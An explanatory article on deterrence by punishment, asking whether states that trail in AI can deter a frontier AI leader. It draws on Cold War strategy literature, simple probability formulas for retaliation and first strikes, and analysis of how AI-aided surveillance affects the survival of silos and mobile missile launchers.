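# Deterrence by punishment: whether weaker states can hold off a rival that leads in AI

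## What deterrence by punishment is and why weaker states rely on it

Deterrence by punishment means preventing an act by threatening to respond with harm that outweighs its gains. A state that relies on it must convince a potential attacker that the response would make an attack not worth launching, but it does not need to be able to stop the attack. The idea is much older than nuclear weapons, but they made it central to world politics because they let a country that would lose any ground war still destroy its enemy's cities.

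Rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has reopened the question of how far deterrence by punishment can protect weaker states. The frontier leader, meaning the state that, with its companies, has the most capable AI systems and can use them militarily, may come to outmatch its rivals by a wide margin. A weaker actor, meaning a state that trails the leader in AI and cannot count on defending itself against it, would then have to rely on threatening to hurt the leader in return. That threat works only if the means of retaliation survive a first strike, the order to retaliate gets through, the retaliation reaches its target, and the leader believes beforehand that it will come.

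### Punishment and denial

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment in a 1959 Princeton research monograph. Deterrence by denial prevents an act by making it likely to fail, as a well-manned border or a dense air defence does. Deterrence by punishment threatens the attacker with harm that would outweigh the gains even if the attack succeeded. Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) then combined deterrence and defence in a single framework for choosing between military policies.

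The difference shows up in the attacker's sums. The Japanese colonel Aihito Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, sets it out with an inequality from the political scientist Alexander George. Deterrence is likely to succeed when the aggressor believes that

p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

where p is the probability of retaliation, C the cost to the aggressor, R the damage it expects to suffer and B the benefit of attacking. Denial usually comes with a high p and a low R, since a defending army will almost certainly fight but can do only so much harm. Punishment comes with a high R and a low p, because a state that retaliates with nuclear weapons invites the same in return and may hesitate.

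Rearranged, the condition is p > B / (B + C + R). Suppose the prize is worth 10. If the attacker's costs and damage would also total 10, the chance of retaliation has to exceed one half. If they would total 990, a chance just above 1 per cent is enough. A threat that its target thinks very unlikely can therefore deter if the harm would be far greater than the prize.

The inequality, however, overstates how well small punishments deter. It assumes that an attacker who suffers retaliation also loses the prize, but punishment, unlike defence, does not take the prize back. If the attacker keeps it, the condition becomes p(C + R) > B. This barely affects the nuclear threat, whose threshold rises from 1 per cent to about 1.01 per cent, but a punishment worth 10 no longer deters an attacker from seizing a prize worth 10, even when the punishment is certain. The change matters for every form of retaliation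 short of nuclear attack.

Snyder conceded that nobody could draw an "absolutely sharp distinction" between denial and punishment. An army defending a border also kills invaders, which is a kind of punishment. Yamashita associates denial with conventional forces and punishment with strategic nuclear weapons, but allows that newer non-nuclear weapons might also be used to punish.

### The power to hurt

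In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of a 1966 book, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a state too weak to win can still have bargaining power because it can hurt its enemy. He treated this power to hurt as separate from military strength. Opposing armies can cancel each other out, but a country can typically hurt its enemy just as much when the enemy can hurt it back, although it may be less willing to do so. Schelling's examples include the Jewish insurgents in Palestine in the late 1940s, who could not expel the British but could make staying painful enough to influence the decision about whether to stay.

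Schelling described the power to hurt as bargaining power. It works only if the victim expects the violence and can avoid it by complying. An enemy who expects to suffer whatever it does has no reason to hold back. The threat also has to work before an attack, because retaliation may kill a hundred million people without stopping a surprise attack that has already been launched.

For most of history the weaker side could seldom use this power on a large scale, because an army had to defeat the opposing army before it could reach the civilians behind it. The Confederacy hoped to devastate enough Union territory to negotiate its independence, but it lacked the means. Germany's V-2 rockets reached Britain late in the Second World War, but they carried only conventional explosives, and too little of them to coerce Britain. Nuclear weapons let a state devastate an enemy it had not defeated, even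 one that was defeating it.

Schelling added a warning that applies directly to AI. If one side can destroy the other's weapons before they fire, the victim loses its power to hurt, however great that power seemed. He gave the example of two gunfighters in a Western town, who can each kill the other, though only the slower one need die.

### First strikes and second strikes

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the other side's retaliatory forces before it can use them. A first strike on Russia, for example, would have to hit its missile silos, truck-mounted launchers, bomber bases and submarines more or less at once. Nuclear strategists traditionally call a completely successful attack of this kind a "splendid first strike", a term Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, used in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours.

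Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Britain relies entirely on submarines for this, so it could still launch missiles from a boat at sea even if an enemy destroyed every naval base in the country.

Counterforce means targeting the other side's weapons, such as missiles in silos, and countervalue means targeting its cities and economy. Schelling read Hiroshima as countervalue in purpose, because the bomb's political target was the survivors in Tokyo. A state with a small arsenal has little choice but countervalue. *World nuclear forces*, the yearly count from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists about 60 warheads for North Korea and 400 land-based intercontinental missiles in service for the United States (Kristensen and Korda 2026). Sixty warheads could cover less than a sixth of those missiles,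 and the United States also has missile submarines, but sixty warheads could destroy many cities. A state with a large arsenal has more options. In June 1962 the US defence secretary Robert McNamara proposed striking Soviet forces first and keeping Soviet cities in reserve as hostages, so that Moscow would have a reason to spare American ones.

Assured retaliation is a posture that relies on the near-certainty that some warheads will survive an attack and reach their targets. China has long been the closest example. It keeps the great majority of its warheads apart from their launchers and promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so it would have to absorb an attack and retaliate with what survived. That is changing slightly. Kristensen and Korda think China may have placed up to 34 warheads with operational forces, and the US Department of Defense believes it is moving towards launch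 on warning, which means firing when sensors detect an incoming attack, before it lands. A state confident that its forces would survive would have less need to fire so quickly.

### The weak deterring the strong

France developed the classic doctrine for a small nuclear arsenal facing a much larger one. In the 1950s, Western Europe depended on an American promise to answer a Soviet invasion with nuclear weapons if necessary. Yamashita recounts that once the Soviet Union could strike the American mainland, Europeans began to doubt that a president would sacrifice American cities for European ones.

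Pierre Gallois, a French air force general turned strategist, concluded that a country in France's position could protect itself with a nuclear force smaller than the Soviet one, as long as it threatened more damage than the conquest of France was worth to Moscow. He reasoned that France was not worth the loss of several of the largest Soviet cities. In George's terms, a smaller country offers an attacker a smaller B, so it can deter with a smaller R. France tested its first nuclear bomb in 1960 under President Charles de Gaulle, who made an independent nuclear force the centre of French defence policy. French strategists call the doctrine *dissuasion du faible au fort*, the deterrence of the strong by the weak.

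Some Americans made a similar argument. Air & Space Forces Magazine's preface to *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), an essay by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, described a growing school of "minimum deterrence". Its followers held that if the United States could devastate the Soviet Union with 500 hydrogen bombs, it mattered little that the Soviets could reply with 5,000. The magazine dismissed this as a facile way to keep defence spending down. Schelling's gunfighters suggest a better objection, which is that the 500 bombs deter only if enough of them would survive a Soviet attack with 5,000.

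The historical record doesn't show whether Gallois was right. The Soviet Union never attacked France, but France was a US ally throughout, so the American arsenal may also have deterred Moscow. France now has about 290 warheads, roughly a fifteenth of Russia's stockpile. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in March 2026 while talking to Germany and other neighbours about nuclear cooperation. By Gallois's logic, a force that protects several countries has to be larger than one that protects France alone, because an attacker would have more to gain.

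### Who leads and who trails

In late 2026 the United States leads in frontier AI, and its companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models. The best models that anyone can download and run are Chinese and are some months behind. Russia trails both countries.

It is much harder to say how much military advantage a lead of some months gives. An essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, cites the scholar Jeffrey Ding's finding that broadly useful technologies such as electricity take years or decades to spread, and that a state's ability to absorb them often matters more than who invented them. The essay also argues that governments may be unable to measure the gap reliably. American and British aircraft confirmed the first Soviet nuclear test by catching fallout on paper filters, but a rival's AI breakthrough would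 leave no such evidence in the air.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) reports that the armed forces of all three countries are adding AI to their conventional systems and to their nuclear command systems. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people and systems that detect an attack, decide how to respond, and send launch orders. Kristensen and Korda stress how secret these systems are, but report that AI is generally assumed to do mostly support work in them, such as predictive maintenance and training simulations.

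The states that trail the leader differ widely in how much harm they could do to it. The table gives SIPRI's estimates of nuclear warheads for January 2026. "Deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and the stockpile also includes those in central storage.

| State | Military stockpile | Of which deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 |
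| China | 620 | 34 |
| France | 290 | 280 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 |
| India | 190 | 12 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 |
| Israel | 90 | 0 |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 |

China and Russia are large nuclear states that are behind in AI. Russia has more warheads than the United States, so it is weaker mainly in economic terms, with an economy about a fifteenth the size. China has the money and the AI industry but far fewer warheads than either country. Its arsenal is growing faster than any other, yet according to SIPRI, even 1,000 Chinese warheads in 2030 would equal only about a quarter of the present American or Russian stockpile.

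North Korea and Pakistan have small arsenals and much less in reserve. SIPRI lists all their warheads as stored, so they would need some preparation before a launch. North Korea probably has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for at least 30 more warheads. Pakistan's main rival is India rather than the leader in AI. In their brief conflict of May 2025, India already struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles.

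Most countries have no nuclear weapons. They can rely on an ally's promise to protect them or look for other ways to hurt a stronger state. Those that rely on an ally may doubt its promise, as France doubted such promises.

### Four threats and a dispute

A nuclear-armed state can threaten to retaliate against the leading state's cities with whatever warheads survive an attack. A state that fears a rival's bid for AI dominance can threaten to sabotage the project, an arrangement proponents call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state with missiles or drones can threaten costly infrastructure such as data centres, a danger demonstrated in the 2026 Iran war. And a state that controls a chokepoint, a supply that few can provide and others cannot quickly replace, can threaten to cut off chips or critical minerals.

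Only the nuclear threat involves damage so great that even a small probability of it is enough to deter. The other three threats are easier to carry out because they are less likely to provoke annihilation in return, but the leader may decide that it can withstand the damage. Sabotage is also partly a form of denial, because wrecking a project makes it fail as well as wasting the money spent on it.

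It is disputed whether the nuclear threat will last. Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, argues in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026) that AI, combined with drones, space sensors and hacked phones, can now track and destroy targets that used to survive by moving or hiding, including submarines and many missiles. He expects this to make the next 15 years more dangerous. If these capabilities improve enough, the leader in AI would be able to disarm a rival before the rival could retaliate. That could give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so.

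Others expect nuclear weapons to limit what a state can gain from an AI lead. Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expect this limit to hold as long as second strikes remain secure. The Modern War Institute's essay grants that a superintelligent system might expose hidden forces, but considers a faster contest between hiding and finding more likely, because AI can also feed false images into a satellite's data or steer underwater drones that imitate a submarine. Much of this disagreement is about how much time hiders would have to adapt. They can counter a new search method if they have some years to do it, and Lalwani accepts that a very sudden leap in AI could change the calculation.

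## What a retaliatory threat needs in order to work

The condition for deterring an attacker that keeps its prize has a simpler form. The frontier leader attacks only if

G > w × D

where G is the gain it expects, less the cost of the attack itself, w is the chance it gives to the weaker actor ordering retaliation, and D is the damage it expects if the order goes out. Defense Priorities, a think tank in Washington, calls the two ingredients of any deterrent its credibility and its severity.

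As in George's inequality, a larger D can make up for a smaller w, so a state whose threat is doubtful has to threaten more damage, as Glaser and Fetter (2016) note in *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, in which each side can devastate the other even after absorbing a first strike.) The leading state's government has to estimate both quantities and may misjudge them. If it is wrongly sure that an attack would destroy the weaker state's force, that force will not deter it, but it can be deterred by a feeble force that it overrates.

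A first strike changes the calculation, because its purpose is to bring D down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper about the race to build powerful AI, sets out the nuclear case for comparison. Suppose that a first strike has a probability π of destroying everything that could hit back. It wins a prize V if it succeeds and brings damage D if it fails, and mounting it costs I. The attacker breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so the smallest prize worth attacking for is

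V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If we leave out I for simplicity, a 50 per cent chance of success means the prize has to be worth as much as the damage. With a 90 per cent chance it has to be worth only a ninth as much, and with a 99 per cent chance only a ninety-ninth. Going from 90 to 99 per cent therefore cuts the required value of the prize to an eleventh. The formula assumes that a rival with weapons left always uses them, and any doubt about that reduces the required value further. The paper contrasts this with the race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. It assumes that the winner would dominate its rivals so completely that they could not strike back, so fear of retaliation would not restrain anyone.

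### Counting the warheads that arrive

For a nuclear force, D depends mostly on how many warheads reach their targets. Wohlstetter, in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, listed six hurdles for any force that has to strike second. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters or evacuation. Most of these fit into a single product:

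E = N × s × c × r × q

E is the expected number of arriving warheads, and N is the number the weaker state has before the attack. The share that survives is s, the chance that a valid order reaches the survivors is c, the share that launch and fly properly is r, and the share that get past missile defences is q. Willingness to retaliate is counted in w, not in c. Shelters and evacuation reduce the damage each arriving warhead does.

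Wohlstetter used the hurdles to dispute a common view of his time, expressed by the journalist Richard Rovere, that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would make aggression a folly even for an enemy with ten thousand warheads. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere was assuming the bombs would arrive. Even if the bombers were kept at ten separate sites, in shelters that could survive anywhere outside a bomb's crater, he argued, each would have about a one in a million chance of surviving an attack.

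The table applies the formula to one force facing two attackers. All the figures are invented and describe no real country.

| | Ordinary attacker | Improved attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads (N) | 300 | 300 |
| Survival (s) | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Working command (c) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Reliability (r) | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Penetration (q) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Expected arrivals (E) | about 12 | about 0.6 |

The improved attacker cuts the expected arrivals by a factor of 19 by reducing survival to a quarter of its former level, command to five-eighths and penetration to a third. Its rival's command system still works half the time, and a tenth of the warheads that reach the attacker's defences still get through. Halving each of the four fractions in the first column would be almost as effective, reducing the expected arrivals from 12 to fewer than one. An attacker can therefore threaten a deterrent by making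 modest progress on several links, without a breakthrough on any of them.

The cost of a disarming strike has usually protected the weaker side. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that such a strike has always been physically possible but unaffordable. It forecasts that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. If the leader's costs fell by that much and its rival's did not, the cost-exchange ratio (what the leader must spend to cancel a weapon, divided by what that weapon cost its rival) would also fall tenfold.

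### When everything fails at once

Even with an average of 0.6 arrivals, the leader faces a 47 per cent chance that at least one warhead lands, if each warhead succeeds or fails independently. Each of the 300 warheads has about a 0.2 per cent chance of getting through, so the chance that all of them fail is 53 per cent.

Warheads do not succeed or fail independently, though, if they all wait for the same order. Suppose the command system has an even chance of working for the whole force or failing for the whole force. The chance that at least one warhead lands is 72 per cent if the system works and zero if it fails, or about 36 per cent overall. If the missile defences also work as a unit, stopping every warhead nine times out of ten and none the tenth time, the overall chance drops to 5 per cent. The average number that land is still 0.6, because about 13 land on the rare occasions when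 the command system works and the defences fail.

Adding warheads cannot make up for a failure that stops all of them at once. Doubling the force to 600 warheads raises the chance that at least one arrives from 47 to 72 per cent if they fail independently. If they share one command system, the chance rises only from 36 to 46 per cent, and no number of warheads could bring it above 50. A second, separate way of sending the launch order would help more than extra warheads.

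Advanced AI could find a flaw shared by every weapon of one type, making it more likely that they all fail together. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), which is mainly about the American deterrent, doubts whether anyone could modify existing systems to protect them against weaknesses that AI discovers. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. The paper favors preparing many different means of attack, so that one discovery can't disable them all. That is a sensible hedge for the United States, but a country with sixty warheads and a few types of missile has much less to diversify.

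How much common failure matters depends on what the leader fears. A leader might consider any nuclear strike on its cities 20 times as bad as the prize is good, however many warheads land. It will then hold back if the chance of a strike exceeds 5 per cent. If retaliation would have a 47 per cent chance of landing at least one warhead, the leader will hold back if it sees more than about an 11 per cent chance that retaliation will be ordered. If retaliation would have only a 5 per cent chance of landing one, even the certainty of retaliation only brings the leader to the break-even point. A leader that minded the tenth lost city as much as the first would care only about the average number of cities lost, which is the same in both cases.

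### How much damage is enough

In the 1960s, the Pentagon under McNamara held that deterrence required "assured destruction", which it defined as the ability to destroy 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry after absorbing a Soviet attack. The *Editorial Note* on the policy in the State Department's published record of American diplomacy reproduces the estimates behind it. A hundred one-megaton warheads would kill 37 million people, or 15 per cent of the population, and destroy 59 per cent of industry. Two hundred would bring those shares to 21 and 72 per cent. The second hundred would do far less damage than the first, and further warheads would add less still.

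The thresholds came mainly from this flattening curve and, as Glaser and Fetter stress, not from any assessment of how much damage Soviet leaders were willing to tolerate. The thresholds are a reasonable guide to when buying more warheads stops being worthwhile, but weak evidence about what deters.

The estimates also left out fire, which spreads destruction beyond the reach of the blast. Later calculations that included fire cut the number of one-megaton weapons needed to kill a fifth of the Soviet population from 200 to about 70, and put the number for the United States at 40. According to Glaser and Fetter, ten 200-kiloton warheads on the centres of the ten largest American cities would nearly end economic activity in areas that produce over a third of the country's output. The 12 weapons that arrive in the invented example could do damage on that scale.

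McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, thought a far smaller threat would be enough. He wrote in 1969 that any real political leader would recognise a decision that brought one hydrogen bomb on one of his own cities as "a catastrophic blunder", and that ten bombs on ten cities would be "a disaster beyond history". Glaser and Fetter largely agree. They cite an official American document according to which the Soviet Union would lose its deterrent if the United States could cut American deaths in a nuclear war from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million. They ask what an American president would do at the risk of 10 million to 40 million deaths but not at the risk of 120 million, and there is no obvious answer.

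If the threat of losing a few cities is enough to deter the leader, analysts still disagree about how sure it must be of losing them. The political scientist Devin Hagerty, writing about India and Pakistan, argued that deterrence needs only "first-strike uncertainty", meaning some doubt in the attacker's mind that it can destroy every weapon before the victim retaliates. The British defence secretary Denis Healey made a similar point about the American promise to defend Europe. He reckoned that Moscow would hold back if it saw a 5 per cent chance that America would keep the promise, but that the allies would not feel safe unless they saw a 95 per cent chance.

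China is the main test case. Fravel and Medeiros (2010), in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, described Chinese strategy as aiming at assured retaliation. Wu (2013), in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, argued instead that China had settled for uncertain retaliation. Wu saw four ways to make retaliation certain even after a surprise attack, none of which China then had: a very large arsenal, a quiet submarine always at sea, silo missiles ready to launch on warning, or mobile missiles that constantly move at random. Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, modeled simplified nuclear exchanges with the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found China's ability to retaliate "far from assured" each time.

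Other governments took China's nuclear force seriously very early. By the mid-1970s China had deployed about 25 DF-3 missiles, which used liquid fuel, needed about four hours to prepare and travelled with a train of service trucks. Even so, a 1974 US intelligence estimate credited China with "a modest but credible nuclear retaliatory capability against the USSR". Chinese leaders became confident in the force only about ten years later, when their missile troops could launch without outside technicians. Wu attributes this difference to worst-case thinking by foreign analysts, who could see that missiles were in the field but not whether the crews could fire them. He concludes that a retaliatory threat needs only missiles that can reach the enemy, can move and are hidden.

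This is good evidence of what analysts believed but weaker evidence of what deterred attacks. The Soviet Union had other reasons not to attack China in the 1970s, and the DF-3 could not reach the American mainland. Wohlstetter also warned against confusing the defender's uncertainty with the attacker's. The attacker chooses the time and can study the defender's weaknesses for years, so it may be much surer of the outcome than the defender supposes. An attacker with better AI would probably know even more. Wu accepts that missile defence complicates the matter, since neither Beijing nor Washington knows where the threshold lies once the leader can also shoot down surviving missiles.

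China no longer seems content with a small nuclear force. Cunningham and Fravel (2015) warned in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* that new American capabilities could push it to enlarge its force or adopt a posture such as launch on warning. Its stockpile has grown from about 240 warheads, the figure in Wu's 2013 article, to 620 this year, according to SIPRI. Defense Priorities reads the buildup as an effort to secure a second strike and avoid American coercion, especially over Taiwan. If so, Beijing has concluded that it needs to be more certain it can retaliate as American means of attack improve.

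### Threats short of nuclear attack

Other kinds of retaliation seldom do permanent harm, so their weight depends on how long the harm lasts. A simple way to estimate D is

D = damage per month × months until the leader recovers or finds a substitute

Threats differ greatly in how long they would delay a rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposes MAIM, describes moves against a rival's AI project that range from spying on its developers, to covertly degrading training runs or making its chips fail more often, to attacking many data centres. Replacing a wrecked data centre takes much longer than finding the fault in a spoiled training run and starting again.

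Suppose, again with invented figures, that cutting off a mineral costs the leader $5 billion a month and that it needs 24 months to develop another source. The total loss is $120 billion, so the threat deters an act worth $60 billion to the leader if it thinks retaliation is more likely than not. If a stockpile and a half-built refinery shortened the 24 months to ten, the loss would fall to $50 billion, and even certain retaliation would not deter the act. Either total would be halved if new supplies arrived gradually and the monthly loss shrank steadily to zero.

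A threat of temporary damage is especially weak against a state that expects an AI lead to benefit it for decades, because that state can accept a bad year to get the lead. The weaker actor needs to be able to repeat the attack whenever the leader recovers. But if all its sabotage relies on one way into the leader's networks, the leader can end the campaign by finding and closing it.

### Why restraint must be rewarded

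The inequality so far assumes that the leader suffers nothing if it holds back. Let v be the chance it gives to suffering the same damage even though it does not attack. It then attacks only if

G > (w − v) × D

so only the difference between the two chances deters. A 90 per cent chance of retaliation means little to a leader that sees an 85 per cent chance of being hit anyway. Schelling put it in terms of a gunman. The threat "One more step and I shoot" works only if it implies "And if you stop I won't."

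The ability to limit damage by striking first may do little to tempt a president into aggression in calm times, but it matters a great deal once he thinks war is coming. Glaser and Fetter note that a leader who expects an enemy to launch can either wait and possibly suffer a first strike, or attack and certainly suffer retaliation. In the upper figure from the official document above, striking first reduces American deaths from 120 million to 40 million. If the United States counted only its own deaths and had nothing else to gain, it would expect to lose fewer people by attacking once it put the chance of a Soviet attack above one in three.

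*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) reports a survey of 1,028 Americans, who each read about an imaginary confrontation with China. The researchers varied China's power and its record of restraint. Respondents were more willing to accept China's demands when they believed both its threat and its promise not to demand more. Greater Chinese power made the threat more believable and the promise less so, while a record of restraint made the promise more believable. Governments in a crisis may respond differently from survey respondents, but if the result carries over, a weaker state has one advantage, since the leader has less reason to fear further demands from it.

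Past cases offer some support for the idea that a threat works only if the target believes that complying will spare it. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a study of attempts to stop states acquiring nuclear weapons, draws on captured Iraqi recordings from the 1990s. Saddam Hussein's government had destroyed its weapons programme, but came to believe that the economic sanctions would stay however much it complied. He told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and chose defiance. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 only after Britain and the United States had worked to convince Muammar Gaddafi that they would not attack him anyway. Eight years later their air power helped to overthrow him, which probably made such assurances harder to believe. Both cases involved making a state give something up, which is harder than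 persuading it not to act, and a deterring state can show its restraint every day by not carrying out its threat.

Promising restraint is harder in a live dispute than in theory. In a podcast summarised by Columbia University's China and the World Program (2023), the China specialists Bonnie Glaser, Jessica Chen Weiss and Thomas Christensen argue that a threat to punish an invasion of Taiwan must be conditional as well as credible. Kuo, Hunzeker and Christopher (2024), in *Scared Strait*, agree that deterrence needs assurances but deny that Washington and Taipei have offered too few.

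Steps that make a threat more believable can make the promise of restraint less believable, a problem that *When Do Threats Work?* calls the assurance dilemma. A weaker nuclear state that adopts launch on warning raises w, because its missiles leave before the attack can destroy them. It also raises v, because a false alarm could launch them at a leader that has done nothing. A state that threatens to sabotage AI projects faces a similar choice. If it attacks every large project it can reach, whether or not the project looks like a bid for dominance, the leader has nothing to gain by keeping its projects modest.

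## Finding and destroying the weaker side's nuclear forces

To destroy a missile, an attacker has to know where it is and land a warhead close enough. A silo is easy to find but can withstand a near miss. A missile truck or a submarine is much more fragile, so it survives only if the attacker cannot find it. Accurate warheads have already removed most of the protection silos once gave. AI could do more to reduce the protection of mobile weapons, and the survival share s in the arriving-warheads formula now depends mainly on those weapons.

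### Silos

A silo is a reinforced shaft in the ground that holds one missile. Two distances decide whether a warhead destroys it. The lethal radius is the greatest distance at which the explosion still wrecks the silo. The circular error probable (CEP) is the median miss distance: half the warheads aimed at a point land within one CEP of it, and half land farther away. If the warheads scatter evenly around the aim point, the chance that one of them destroys the silo is

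1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / CEP)²)

A warhead has a 50 per cent chance of destroying its target when its lethal radius equals its circular error probable (CEP), the distance from the aim point within which half of such warheads land. Halving the CEP raises the chance to 94 per cent, and doubling it lowers the chance to 16 per cent. Explosive power matters less than accuracy because the lethal radius grows only with about the cube root of the power, so halving the CEP helps the attacker about as much as making the bomb eight times as powerful.

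"The New Era of Counterforce", a 2017 article in *International Security* by the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, traces the effect of better accuracy. According to their summary for the Belfer Center, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance in 2017. By the formula, the ratio of lethal radius to CEP rose from about 0.37 to about 1.8. If the lethal radius were 200 metres, the typical miss would have shrunk from about 540 metres to 110. Lieber and Press attribute the improvement to better missile guidance and better knowledge of the submarine's own position.

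To destroy 99 per cent of a missile field, an attacker would have needed about 49 of the 1985 warheads per silo, but it needs only two of the 2017 warheads. Cold War planners also worried about "fratricide", in which one attacking warhead's explosion destroys or deflects the next. Lieber and Press think accuracy has solved this problem, as Ludvik (2017) explains in *Article Review 88*. In their view, a modern warhead that reaches its target does not miss, so the attacker needs a spare only in case the first warhead breaks down on the way, and then there is no explosion in the spare's path.

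More accurate weapons can also carry smaller warheads, which the attacker can explode high enough above the ground to avoid most radioactive fallout. Lieber and Press argue that some strikes would therefore create almost no fallout and kill far fewer people. Ludvik adds that precise conventional weapons may be able to destroy silos too, and that governments that considered disarming a rival in past crises strongly preferred conventional weapons. A president might be more willing to order such a strike than one that would kill millions.

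AI adds little to an attack on silos, since the attacker already knows where they are and can hit them. Private researchers found China's new silo fields on commercial satellite images. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, simulates an American strike on China's silos with either type of US submarine-launched warhead and concludes that China should not currently expect any silos to survive.

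Silos can still use up the attacker's warheads. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026) reports that China has built some 320 of them in three desert fields since 2020. Arms Control Today's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* gives a Pentagon estimate that about 100 of the new silos held missiles. An attacker that could not tell which ones were full would have to hit them all. At two warheads per silo, it would use 640 warheads, more than a third of the 1,770 the United States has deployed, to destroy about 100 missiles.

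A weaker state could avoid losing its missiles in a first strike by launching them on warning of the attack, if it had time. The blogger pimpale estimates in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while a country's leaders would need 15 or more to assess the warning and order a launch. A country that keeps its warheads in storage, as China mostly does, cannot launch on warning unless it loads some missiles beforehand.

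### Mobile launchers

A mobile launcher is a large truck that carries and fires a missile. If its top speed is v and the attacker last saw it a time t ago, it may be anywhere within a distance v × t of where it was seen. The area to search is π(vt)², which grows with the square of t. The table assumes that v is 60 km/h.

| Time unseen | Farthest distance | Area to search | Warheads needed to cover it |
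|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 km | 314 km² | 11 |
| 30 minutes | 30 km | 2,830 km² | 100 |
| 1 hour | 60 km | 11,300 km² | 400 |
| 4 hours | 240 km | 181,000 km² | 6,400 |

The last column assumes that each warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres, an invented figure. The column somewhat overstates the attacker's task, because the launchers are heavy trucks that need roads or firm ground, and the attacker can ignore places they cannot reach.

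A launcher can keep moving until the warhead arrives. Suppose that satellites pass every 10 minutes, analysts take 5 minutes to spot the launcher, commanders take 20 minutes to order the strike, and the missile flies for 15 minutes. The launcher would have 50 minutes to move and could be anywhere in an area of 7,850 km². If AI cut the analysis to 30 seconds and the decision to 90 seconds, the total would fall to 27 minutes and the area to 2,290 km². Even with this large reduction, on the table's assumption the attacker would need 81 warheads for one launcher.

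To destroy more mobile launchers, an attacker would need weapons that arrive sooner or accept new target positions in flight. The Chinese analysts Li Bin and Nie Hongyi, in a paper summarised by the Union of Concerned Scientists (2009), argued that American submarines close to China made its launchers' mobility less protective, because the submarines' missiles had less far to fly. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the side hiding its launchers can respond by building faster trucks. Increasing a launcher's speed from 60 to 85 km/h doubles the area it could be in when the missile arrives.

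Whatever its weapons, the attacker has to see the launcher almost continuously, which optical satellites cannot do. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, calculate that night and cloud limit these satellites to seeing the ground about 30 per cent of the time over land. There are also gaps between satellite passes. The American company Planet has 21 SkySat satellites that photograph a target about six times a day, or once every four hours on average. Planet hopes to reach 30 passes a day, which would still leave an average of 48 minutes between pictures.

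Radar works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar combines the echoes a satellite collects along its path into a picture as detailed as one from a much larger antenna. Another method detects moving vehicles by a small shift in the frequency of their echoes, although the satellite's own speed makes that shift hard to isolate.

In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 large radar satellites that would have cost $66 billion to $95 billion to build and run for 20 years. It could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Raising that to 75 per cent would have taken 88 satellites, and each additional one would have cost about $1 billion. Congress had already cancelled an early programme over concerns about cost.

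Such satellites have since become far cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE has launched 18 radar satellites that cost $5 million to $10 million each. Their power and antenna size suggest that each can search for moving vehicles about a hundredth as fast as one of the large satellites. Roughly 2,000 would therefore match the 21 large ones, for $10 billion to $20 billion before launch costs. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could watch the Earth's surface persistently. The high price of radar satellites helped to protect launchers in 2007, but price no longer protects them much from a rich state.

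No human staff could review that many images, so the attacker would depend on AI. Winter-Levy thinks the task suits machine learning well. The United States probably collects more data than its analysts can process, and China has paraded many of its launchers through Beijing, providing pictures for training the software.

False alarms are a serious difficulty, however. If a country had 100 launchers that resembled ordinary heavy trucks, and 300,000 such trucks, software that classified 99.9 per cent of vehicles correctly would flag about 300 ordinary trucks along with the launchers. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile truck that looked just like an ordinary one, and Fetter and Sankaran judge that even the sharpest satellite images could not have revealed the difference. Software that followed every vehicle out of a known missile base would not need to recognise launchers by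 their looks, but it would lose track of any that entered a tunnel or covered road.

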